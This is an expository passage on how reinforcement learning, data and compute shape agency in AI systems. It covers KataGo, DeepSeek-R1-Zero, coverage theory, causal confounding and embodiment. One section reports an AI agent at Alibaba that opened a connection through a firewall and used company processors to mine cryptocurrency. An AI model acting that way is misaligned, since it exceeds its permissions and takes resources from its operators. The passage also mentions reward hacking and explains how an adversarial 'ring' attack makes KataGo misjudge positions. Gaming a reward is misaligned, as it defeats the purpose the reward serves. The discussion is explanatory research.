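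The first opponent they trained won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early, when the scoring rules favoured the opponent. After the team blocked that trick, a second opponent found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures them. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

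The attacker loses to amateur Go players, and training it took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. One member of the team, a strong player, learned the attack from game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

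KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. That stopped the original attacker, but further training produced new ones. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested stronger defences, including nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other. The table shows how often attackers won. Search is the number of continuations KataGo simulated before each move, and the paper puts the superhuman threshold at 64.

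| KataGo's defence | Attack | Search | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| Ring positions, to May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | Needless gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring and gift positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring | 512 | 81% |
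| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker from the nine rounds, trained for longer | 65,536 | 42% |

Search helps KataGo but doesn't remove its weakness. Replacing its network with a transformer didn't remove it either, so Tseng and colleagues suspected that self-play was the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may settle into habits that never expose a weakness the copies share. The Othello network trained on championship games had a similar problem.

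KataGo has the exact rules of Go built in, so the error lies in its judgement of who is winning. This judgement is excellent in ordinary play, but it is badly wrong in some positions that a novice could learn to handle. KataGo has been widely used since its release in 2019, yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before their attack. So an agent can be superhuman by any normal test and still be easy to beat for someone who looks for its weaknesses. The attackers needed a copy of KataGo to practise on, and a copy of a private system would be harder to get. But the ring attack sometimes worked on other Go programs without any practice against them.

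### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

A language model can't easily play against itself at mathematics, but a program can check its answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first showing it worked examples of good reasoning. They called the result R1-Zero. The base model had 671 billion parameters and had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens.

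At each training step the model answered 32 questions in maths, programming and logic, 16 times each. A program scored the answers by simple rules. It compared final answers in maths with the correct ones and ran the model's code on a set of tests. The model got a further reward for writing its reasoning before its answer in the required format, but no part of the reward depended on how it reasoned. Over 10,400 steps it made about 5.3 million attempts, close to the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's first run.

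The model's first-attempt score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When it answered each problem several times and the researchers took the most common answer, it solved 86.7% of the problems, considerably more than the average human competitor.

The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model increasingly checked its work, went back over doubtful steps and tried other approaches. At one stage it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when it reconsidered something. These habits spread because answers that contained them were right more often, even though nobody had rewarded the habits directly.

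Training on outcomes improved what R1-Zero was rewarded for, but not other qualities. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it scored 46.6% on a test of following instructions, down from the base model's 58.6%. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly less accurate. That drop in accuracy is a small example of outcomes favouring an alien way of working.

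The habit of checking one's work was probably already in the pretraining data, and reinforcement learning made it common. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. They think this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then pick out.

### New abilities or more frequent old ones

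Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this is all such training does. They use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves each one 5% of the time. After training, the model solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 5%. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only the first.

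Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of open models, on maths, programming and questions about pictures. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but their base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. The team read the base model's successful answers to 25 very hard problems in one test and found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of the problems, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. The reasoning that the trained models produced was also fairly likely under the base models. The team concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can solve, and that a model can get past this limit by learning from a stronger model's answers.

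However, a 2025 study known as ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer on a mixture of reasoning tasks and reported solution strategies beyond those of its base model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the newest evidence, supports both sides. Most often, it too found that training raised the score for one attempt and lowered it for 1,024 attempts. But on a task called BoxNet, which the base model hardly ever solved, training raised a Qwen model's score from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024. Adding some programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a set of coding contests.

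Cheng and colleagues also had the Qwen model answer 240 questions 16 times each, before and after training, and compared the methods it used. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster search. These methods may not have been new, however, because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from a set of 16 answers 44% of the time.

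Their explanation splits an answer into choosing a strategy and carrying it out. In their mathematical model, training removes strategies that get little support from the training problems and keeps the base model's relative preferences among the rest. If the base model chose three strategies 60%, 30% and 10% of the time and only the last two survived, the trained model would choose them 75% and 25% of the time. Coverage grows when a test needs a surviving strategy that the base model rarely chose, and shrinks when it needs a strategy that training removed. The mathematical model shows that coverage can grow without new strategies. Because it assumes a fixed list of strategies, it can't show whether training ever creates new ones.

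Saying that a behaviour was "already in the base model" can also mean very little. A program that plays chess at random could, in principle, play a perfect game. With about 30 legal moves per turn, its chance of playing 40 particular moves in a row is about 1 in 10^59. In that sense, AlphaZero's training only made existing behaviour more frequent. Yue's result is informative because the base models succeeded within a realistic number of attempts, so the training in that study had not moved them very far from their starting point.

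An agent's usefulness depends mostly on how often it succeeds. One right answer in a thousand attempts helps only if somebody can recognise it, and an agent that sends an email or deletes a file may get only one attempt. Gains in reliability also compound over long tasks. In a ten-step task, raising the success rate per step from 5% to 90% raises the chance of finishing from about one in 10 trillion to 35%. Training that only makes known steps more reliable can therefore let a model complete whole tasks that the base model, in practice, could not.

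### Returns to more reinforcement learning

Pretraining error falls along a smooth curve towards a floor. Reinforcement learning follows a different curve, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on measuring it. They trained models on maths problems and tracked the pass rate R on 1,000 similar problems they had held back:

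R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the training compute, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute. With B = 2, a model has made 20% of its total gain at half of C_mid, 80% at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid, after which more of the same training adds very little.

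The team fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 processor hours, and the second half closely followed the forecast. Later fits may not always work so well, since Cheng and colleagues found that the reliability of such forecasts varied with the training data and the subject of the test.

Many popular refinements, such as the order of the problems, mostly changed how fast a model approached its performance ceiling, but other choices changed the ceiling itself. Doing the network's final calculations with more precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, and a different formula for the adjustment step also raised it substantially. Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model also had a higher ceiling, and it passed the final performance of a model with 8 billion parameters after using a sixth of the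 smaller model's reinforcement learning compute.

This kind of ceiling gives Rao's fifth premise little support. It is specific to a particular model, method and set of problems, and nothing in the formula ties it to human ability. The curve is also S-shaped partly because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. AlphaGo Zero's win rate against a fixed opponent would also flatten while its Elo rating kept rising. But a ceiling of 0.61 is well below 100%, so these models reached a real limit that more of the same training would not have removed.

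Developers had room to use much more compute for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues report that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, and that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

### Rewards that a program can check

This training depends on how the model's outputs are scored. A simple program can check a maths answer or test software, but it can't tell whether an essay is good or a business plan is wise. Developers can train a second network to imitate human judgements and use its output as the reward, but the first network then learns to exploit the second one's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. For this reason, Guo and colleagues avoided using such networks for reasoning tasks. They did use them to make the finished R1 model more helpful, but only in the last 400 of the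 1,700 steps in its second round of reinforcement learning, because longer training with them risked reward hacking.

Exact rules can fail too, because training rewards a program that passes every test, even if it is wrong in cases the tests leave out, just as much as a correct one. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the freedom that lets reinforcement learning discover strategies without human precedent also lets it earn rewards in ways that defeat their purpose. Its example of a useful discovery is AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which went against centuries of conventional wisdom.

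Guo and colleagues expect machines trained this way to surpass people at any task that a program can reliably check, however hard the task is for people. That seems too strong, because training can't reward a success the model never produces, and checking can be slow. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took so long, and R1 had hardly improved on its predecessor there. Still, superhuman performance should come first on tasks where attempts take little time and compute and the checks are reliable.

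### Which dial produces agency

Of the dials described at the start, compute for reinforcement learning affects agency most directly, because only reinforcement learning rewards a system for reaching a goal. In *Goals Without Authors*, LawZero, a nonprofit that develops AI designed not to have goals, says that pretraining on text by people who pursue goals gives a model the beginnings of agency, which reinforcement learning then strengthens. It cites 2024 work by Margaret Li and colleagues, who found a trade-off between predicting the full range of human text and acting as a coherent agent. The Go networks showed the same trade-off, since the better predictor of human moves was the weaker player.

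LawZero also worries about goals that nobody intended. Its main example is an AI agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that opened a connection through the firewall and used company processors to mine cryptocurrency. The incident shows that such behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show which stage of training caused it.

How far reinforcement learning can go depends largely on the other kinds of scaling. AlphaZero could start from random play because even random games can end in a win, which gave it a result to learn from. R1-Zero needed a base model that could already solve some of its training problems, and reinforcement learning can take larger base models further. More computation for each move or answer helps both during and after training, as AlphaGo Zero's search and R1-Zero's long answers show.

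R1-Zero was barely an agent, because it answered one question at a time and nothing in its surroundings responded. The same training loop works if an attempt consists of commands to a computer and the score depends on the computer's final state. Khatri and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with many of the abilities that let current models act as agents.

Rao's fourth premise was that more parameters and compute only strengthen what a system already has. This is most accurate for the models he was writing about in 2022, because a larger GPT-3 would still have had no training in reaching goals. Adding that training was a change of method, but developers have since been able to scale reinforcement learning too.

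## Data conditions: causes, coverage and the results of acting

Reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so something has to produce them first. R1-Zero got them from pretraining on data that contained a lot of mathematics and code. Rao's second premise is that a powerful agent needs worldlike data, but it is hard to tell whether a given dataset qualifies. Three narrower conditions are easier to check. The data have to show what causes what, make successful behaviour likely enough for training to reward it, and at some point include the results of the system's own actions. The same conditions apply to text, video and game records.

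### A hospital whose records mislead

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half of them mildly ill and half severely ill. A treatment helps both groups, and doctors give it to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| | Treated patients who recovered | Untreated patients who recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 95 of 100 | 360 of 400 |
| Severe illness | 200 of 400 | 30 of 100 |
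| Everyone | 295 of 500 (59%) | 390 of 500 (78%) |

If the records leave out how ill each patient was, a perfect predictor will predict a 59% chance of recovery for treated patients and 78% for untreated patients. These predictions are correct as long as the doctors decide whom to treat. But if the hospital lets the model choose the option with the higher predicted chance, it will withhold the treatment from everyone. Then 60% of patients will recover, compared with 72.5% if everyone got the treatment.

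The predictor answers a question about seeing, while the hospital needs an answer about doing. If S is severity, A is the treatment decision and O is the outcome, the two quantities are

seeing: P(O | A) = Σ P(O | S, A) × P(S | A)

doing: P(O | do(A)) = Σ P(O | S, A) × P(S)

The sums are over mild and severe illness. Of the patients doctors treated, 80% were severely ill, so seeing gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 59%. If the hospital treated everyone, half of those treated would be severely ill, so doing gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 72.5%. Severity is a confounder, meaning it affects both the decision to treat and the outcome.

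Ten million more records of this kind would only make the wrong answer more precise, and a larger network would learn the same percentages. Scaling helps if the records contain indirect evidence of severity. For example, a better model might work out from nurses' notes how ill each patient was and compare patients who were similarly ill. Without such evidence, somebody has to record severity or assign the treatment at random, as in a clinical trial.

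### Mistaking an action for evidence

A model that predicts an expert's actions can go wrong in a similar way when it acts in the expert's place. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert knew beforehand.

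In these records, whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random, because the expert's choices look random in the data. It then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, because it treats its own choice as if the expert had made it. The real chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion.

Feedback doesn't always correct the mistake. In another of their examples there are five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model that imitates the expert tries machine 3 and wins nothing. On that evidence alone, the chance that machine 3 is the best one falls from 20% to 8%. But if the model also counts its own choice as evidence, the chance becomes

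(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 33%.

So losing on a machine makes the model more confident in that machine. In two of three sample 20-round runs, a model that made this mistake settled on a wrong machine. A model that treated its choices as interventions, and learned only from their results, was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three of its runs.

Language models face this problem because whatever they write becomes part of their input. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that wrongly says the menu has cheeseburgers and keeps returning to them, even when the customer repeatedly says it has tacos instead. The effect is small when the rest of the input reveals what the expert knew.

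More demonstrations don't remove the delusion. Even a dataset with every possible sequence of choices and results would have the same flaw, because an expert with hidden knowledge produced it. One way to remove it is for an expert to show the model what to do in the situations that the model itself gets into. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) suggests that a model can learn the structure of a task from ordinary records, which takes most of the data, and then lose the delusion with relatively little further training on the right distribution.

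This gives a precise meaning to part of Rao's requirement that an agent separate itself from the world. The agent has to distinguish what it did from what it observed. Ortega and colleagues compare this to the copy of each movement command that the brain sends to its sensory system, which may be why people can't tickle themselves. Ordinary text prediction doesn't teach the distinction, but a system that works only with text could still learn it in another way.

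### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) show in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a system can learn how to find out causes just by reading, despite what these examples might suggest.

In one experiment, an agent acted in a simulated world with five variables, A to E, and the causal links between them changed in every episode. The agent first had enough steps to set each variable once and see what happened. It then had to make a particular variable as large as possible. During training, it only imitated records of an expert who tested every variable and then took the best action.

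In the training records, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then tested the agent in worlds where E depended most strongly on a path through D. The agent discovered this dependence from its own experiments and earned nearly the maximum reward. Its actions were closer to the best strategy than to simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value so far or relying on correlations.

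In a version with ten variables, a cue indicated which five mattered in that episode. The agent learned to test only those five, even when the records never included that combination. So it learned a procedure for investigating new situations, not just a list of causes.

The expert in this study started out ignorant and learned everything through experiments that appear in the record, while the expert with the boxes already knew the answer and the record didn't show how. This difference probably explains much of why imitation worked here and failed with the boxes. It also suggests that a laboratory notebook is better training data for an agent than a list of correct decisions.

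Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond pretraining. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the answer was always one of the same two properties. The model could handle cases where the answer was the third property, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

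All of these worlds were small and allowed few experiments. The researchers also chose the language model's examples for how well they worked on the two familiar properties. The agents had to be able to intervene during the test, since watching wasn't enough. So the study shows that passive training can produce the skill of experimenting, but not how far the skill extends in a messy world.

The internet partly meets the causal condition because it contains many scientific papers, repair guides and accounts of people debugging software. As Lampinen and colleagues note, an experiment performed by someone else is still an experiment, not just an observation. More text of this sort helps, but more records of unexplained decisions by people with private information do not.

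### The arithmetic of rare successes

Suppose an agent knows enough about causes to recognise a good plan, but gets each step right only half the time. It will complete a 20-step task in 0.5²⁰ of its attempts, or about one in a million. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it will succeed in 0.9²⁰ of them, or about one in eight.

This greatly affects reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. With 16 attempts per group, the weaker agent will succeed at least once in about one group in 65,000, compared with 87% of groups for the stronger agent. Giving the weaker agent a thousand times as many attempts would help only as much as raising its success rate per step from 50% to 71%.

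Pretraining can provide that improvement because it corrects every token separately. A model that gets the first three steps of a proof right and the fourth wrong still learns from each step, whereas under a reward for the finished proof, the whole attempt counts as a failure. Coverage, the probability that a model gives to behaviour that would succeed, therefore connects the two stages of training.

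### Why prediction error can miss it

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure of how badly a model neglects the responses in its data. If the data give a response y the probability π(y) and the model gives it π̂(y), then

Cov_N = the probability that π(y)/π̂(y) ≥ N,

for a response drawn from the data. With N = 100, the measure is the share of responses that the model makes at least a hundred times too rare. Lower values mean better coverage.

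A model's excess error, meaning its prediction error above the floor, is the average logarithm of the ratio between each response's true probability and the probability the model gives it. This average can be low even when the model is badly wrong on a small part of the data. Suppose model A makes every response 20 times too rare, so its excess error is ln 20, or about 3. Model B is almost perfect on 99% of responses but makes the other 1% e¹⁰⁰ times too rare, so its excess error is only about 1. If that 1% contains the solutions to hard problems, model B will effectively never produce them despite its lower error, while model A will if it gets enough attempts and somebody can recognise a good one.

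Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for a simple method called Best-of-N, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. They think reinforcement learning needs something similar, though researchers understand that case less well.

Low prediction error guarantees some coverage, but the guarantee weakens quickly as answers get longer. A model whose error is 0.14 above the floor on each token, like the largest one in the earlier scaling table, is about 140 above it over a 1,000-token answer. Real models often succeed within a few tries, although that figure alone would allow the number of attempts needed to be astronomical.

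The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* helps to explain this. Coverage improves faster with more data than prediction error does, and it is largely unaffected by answer length. In experiments on a graph reasoning task, excess error grew in proportion to answer length, while coverage stayed about the same. Coverage also better predicted whether a model would find a solution given many attempts. In some runs, coverage got worse late in training while error kept falling, so the model with the lowest error wasn't always the best to train further.

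The theorem assumes that the model can represent the data and that the data contain successful responses with reasonable probability. Chen and colleagues say there is little hope for a task that the data don't cover. An alien model may lack this coverage. A network that has seen only planetary orbits, however large, could cover orbits very well but cover almost none of the actions needed to book a flight.

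### What reward finds and what it loses

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, late 2026) shows how rare a useful action can be before training with reward no longer finds it. The researchers trained small language models on 9 million games in a puzzle world where, for example, a key usually opens a chest. The key fails by bad luck one time in five, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer will work. If the lock changes 5% of the time, two failures in a row raise the probability of a change from 5% to 57%, so the player should switch to the hammer. This is a version of the blocked-route test.

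Before reinforcement learning, the models switched about as often as the players in their data, choosing the hammer 56% of the time after two failures. After reinforcement learning, they chose it 77% of the time in that situation. They also became less likely to switch after a single failure, when the key was still the better choice.

The researchers then made early switching rarer in the pretraining data. When it appeared in at most one in 232 of the relevant decisions, the model didn't learn it in any of 90 runs. Reinforcement learning made the switch even rarer, because the key kept earning rewards.

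The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won predicted whether a run would learn to switch. A run had a 10% chance of learning with about 10 such groups, a 50% chance with 35 and a 90% chance with 80. The total number of attempts was a poor predictor, because a second success in the same group adds little. With 102,400 attempts, nine runs out of ten learned to switch when the attempts were in groups of 4, but only one out of ten did when they were in groups of 256.

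At the level where no run had succeeded with the original amount of training, 15 of 20 succeeded with four or eight times as much. For a switch ten times rarer still, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues estimate that a 50% chance of success would take about 40 times the original training. Successful runs usually learned to switch for all nine rules tested, and in one case this included a rule on which the run had never tried the alternative tool. The reason for counting successful groups should apply to large models too, but the figure of 35 probably won't, because the models tested were tiny and the puzzles simple.

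Experiments on larger models fit this picture. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, and reports that the original model could already solve every one within 64 tries. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning at the scale of a trillion parameters, the share of problems solved within 1,024 tries rose early in training and then levelled off, while the share solved at the first try kept rising. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), models that initially had almost no chance of producing the desired output did not learn it at all from a simple reward.

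Good coverage at the start may not last either. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a basic form of reinforcement learning can make the best answer exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising, even if the model initially gave that answer at least one time in six.

A simplified case shows how this can begin. A model gives the best answer, worth 1, 20% of the time and a decent answer, worth 0.9, 60% of the time. Its other answers are worth 0, so its average is 0.74. In this basic method, each answer gets a push equal to its probability times its advantage over the average. The push is 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052 for the best answer and 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096 for the decent one, so the decent answer's lead in probability grows.

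Training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the base model, but Huang and colleagues show that this doesn't prevent the collapse. They recommend penalizing distance from a recent version of the model instead, and regularly replacing that version with a newer one. They prove that this works for a simplified class of models, and note that some developers already do something similar.

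More of the same data can therefore meet the coverage condition if the right behaviour appears in it often enough. If that behaviour hardly ever appears, the system needs another kind of help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gave a model a teacher's guidance on a small number of problems that were slightly too hard for it. Once some attempts succeeded, ordinary reinforcement learning could strengthen the new reasoning. Robots can also benefit from broader pretraining. In a simulated task with a cube, *TMRL* (2026) found that ordinary imitation never succeeded from unfamiliar starting positions, however many attempts it made, while a method that encouraged a wider range of actions sometimes succeeded.

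### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human data can't provide the first example of a success that no person has ever had. They think that useful human data is running out and that, by definition, it doesn't contain new theorems and technologies. They argue that an agent that acts and observes the results gets new data that keep pace with its ability.

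"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes four changes. Agents should learn over months or years instead of in short conversations. They should act on the world directly, by running code or operating instruments, and not only by talking to people. Their rewards should come from the results of their actions, not from an expert's opinion of the plan. They should also be free to reason in ways that don't imitate human thought.

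The change in rewards matters most for superhuman agency. An agent can learn that an odd-looking cake recipe tastes wonderful if people eat the cake and report back, but not if an expert scores the recipe just by reading it. Silver and Sutton call feedback from people who ate the cake a grounded reward, and list many other possible sources, including exam results, energy use and heart rate. Such signals could also ease the coverage problem, because many of them improve gradually and so reward partial progress.

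They add a thought experiment about inherited mistakes. A system trained only on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 1,000 years ago might do so in terms of God. People got past these ideas by testing them against the world, so an agent that only imitates people could keep the errors of its own period. The danger is smaller where the records contain evidence against the beliefs of the people who wrote them, as with astronomical tables compiled by people who thought the Sun went round the Earth.

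### How human records and experience combine

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Sutton, replied in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) that imitation and experience are complementary. Models trained with reinforcement learning had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and written whole applications, and Patel argues that nobody could have trained them to do so without starting from human data. He adds that starting from human games didn't stop AlphaGo from becoming superhuman.

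The rarity of success by chance supports Patel on this point. AlphaZero could learn even from random games, but a program that typed random characters would essentially never write a working application, so it would get no reward to learn from. Even Silver and Sutton's leading example, DeepMind's formal mathematics program AlphaProof, was trained on about a hundred thousand human proofs before it generated a hundred million of its own.

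Patel concedes that Sutton has identified real gaps. A language model uses most of its lifetime compute after training, when it normally learns nothing lasting. A model also learns very little from each attempt during reinforcement learning. If the only feedback on an attempt of tens of thousands of tokens is whether it succeeded, that feedback carries at most one bit of information. An animal learns much more from an afternoon of exploring because it also remembers what it saw.

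By late 2026, according to Huang and colleagues, the successful approach was to pretrain a capable base model on large amounts of data and then improve it with reward. Human records provide the coverage, and the model's own attempts provide the results of acting. Some researchers want to drop the human records. Huang and Lin, investors in Silver's new company, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it will build a system that discovers all its knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining. Han et al., in *Position*, propose learning to reason through reinforcement learning on invented tasks, with factual knowledge stored in a separate memory. Both approaches would need some other way to make early successes common, such as rewarding partial progress or starting with easy tasks.

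As the results on ideal learners implied, human records can replace an agent's own experience only where somebody has tried the same action under similar conditions. Those records also can't show how to recover from a mistake that only this agent makes. For much the same reason, the Manhattan network trained only on shortest paths got lost after a few detours. More human text won't fill these gaps, so an agent needs a different kind of data for them.

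Once a system can act and observe the results, though, more compute produces more of that data, so this condition is unusually easy to scale wherever a computer can run the environment. Elsewhere, more compute doesn't make events happen faster, so the system has to wait for the results. Silver and Sutton give the example of a new drug, which still needs trials in patients even if an AI designs it overnight.

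## Whether the data must come from a body in the physical world

An AI that designs drugs may not need a body, even though drug trials need patients. Rao's second premise leaves this open because it calls for worldlike data, not a robot. A child's experience comes through a body, comes from one world with the same physical laws everywhere, and includes the results of the child's actions. Researchers can train an AI on data with some of these features but not others and see what it learns.

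### The case for a body

Rao's most convincing argument for a body concerns movement. When a child turns her head, the view shifts in a way that depends on how far she turned, so her data include her actions. A photograph on the internet shows what somebody saw, but not what they did to see it. Rao adds that a robot can register what happens to its body, as we do through pain. Such a robot could learn which changes it causes and which ones threaten it, neither of which can be learned directly from web pages.

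The best-known argument that text isn't enough is a thought experiment by the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) in *Climbing towards NLU*. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, which stands for a language model, taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually it starts answering in place of one of the islanders. Its answers may be convincing during small talk. But if the other islander is running from a bear and asks what to do with two sticks, the octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is. Guerzhoy (2024) explains in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* that the argument predicts harder questions will expose a language model's shallow understanding.

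That prediction now looks wrong, since current language models give sensible advice about bears. They do have an advantage over the octopus, which has overheard only two people, because they have been trained on a great many accounts of bears, sticks and fights. Bender and Koller's argument about meaning remains. They hold that nothing in text connects the word "bear" to bears, however much of it a system is trained on.

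Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues instead on engineering grounds that scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI, as the AI news site Transformer reports in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. The article's author learned to drive in about 50 hours of supervised practice, whereas language models have been trained on driving manuals and still can't drive a car. On this view, the models lack what a person gets from looking, moving and making mistakes.

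LeCun's alternative is a design called JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), which learns from video and other sensory data without predicting every detail. If a video shows a ball rolling under a tree, a model that has to predict each pixel will use much of its capacity on the fluttering leaves, which it can't predict anyway. JEPA turns the present scene and the next one into short lists of numbers and learns to predict the second list from the first, so it can leave out the leaves and keep the ball. Training has to prevent the model from giving every scene the same list, which would make its predictions perfect but useless. LeCun would add a second system that acts, learns from the consequences and applies what it learned in new situations.

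### What text carries

Rao thought that internet data were not about anything. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that learning from language is learning about our world, because the people who wrote the text all live in that world and wrote much of it to tell each other about it. It holds that text is enough if understanding means structural knowledge, but concedes that if understanding means being able to act physically, a system also needs motor skills and some way to connect them to words.

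Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, helps to explain how text could teach a system about actions. Let h be everything that has happened so far, a the next action, and o what the agent observes afterwards. Then

p(a, o | h) = p(a | h) × p(o | h, a).

The first factor on the right is a policy, and the second is a model of what actions do. A system can also work backwards and infer the action from what came before and after it. Next-word prediction can train all of these abilities, depending on where the sentence breaks off:

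- "The soil was dry, so she …" asks for an action that suits the situation.
- "She knocked over the full jug and …" asks for a consequence.
- "The floor was wet because she had …" asks for the action that explains a result.

In this respect text can be better than silent video, which shows what moved but not what the person was trying to do or what commands reached the muscles. But people rarely write down what everybody knows from handling things, such as how hard to grip an egg. Text also has the problem of hidden causes described earlier, because a writer may not mention why somebody acted.

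*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that the octopus argument is most forceful if only causal or informational contact with things can give a representation its content. The alternative view is that a match in structure can supply some of that content. Suppose the octopus has learned only the distances between a hundred named towns. These determine the shape of the map, but not its orientation or whether it is mirrored. Given a chart that marks the towns with unlabelled dots, the octopus can work out which name belongs to which dot, because an irregular pattern fits in only one way.

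*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that words and images match in this way, because simple linear maps can connect a language model's representations with those of a vision model. It concludes that the octopus could learn what the islanders' words refer to. In practice the match is looser than in the example of the towns. In the large comparisons of text and vision models described earlier, the representations matched better on broad categories than on fine detail, so an octopus using this method might be more reliable at working out that a word refers to an animal than that it refers to a bear.

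*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) replies that a word refers to something because of the word's history, not because the speaker has experienced the thing. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet he could still talk about elms because he had learned the word from a community that included people who could tell them apart. This is a good answer about meaning, but it is less helpful on whether a model could act competently, because someone who can't tell the two trees apart would do badly at a job that required felling only the elms.

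An agent that works on a computer avoids much of the gap because it acts by writing text. A command to delete a file causes the deletion rather than describing it, and the computer can return its response as text. The agent never has to match the word "file" to an object that it sees or touches.

One critic of Rao's essay added that the internet stores text and pictures but also connects webcams, satellites, microscopes, telescopes and seismographs, along with robot arms, traffic lights and railway points. A system with access to all of these could observe more of the physical world than any person can, and could change a good deal of it. So a system could be in contact with the world without having one compact body. The argument doesn't apply to GPT-3, which learned from stored text and wasn't connected to any of those devices during training.

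### Cars, robots and generated worlds

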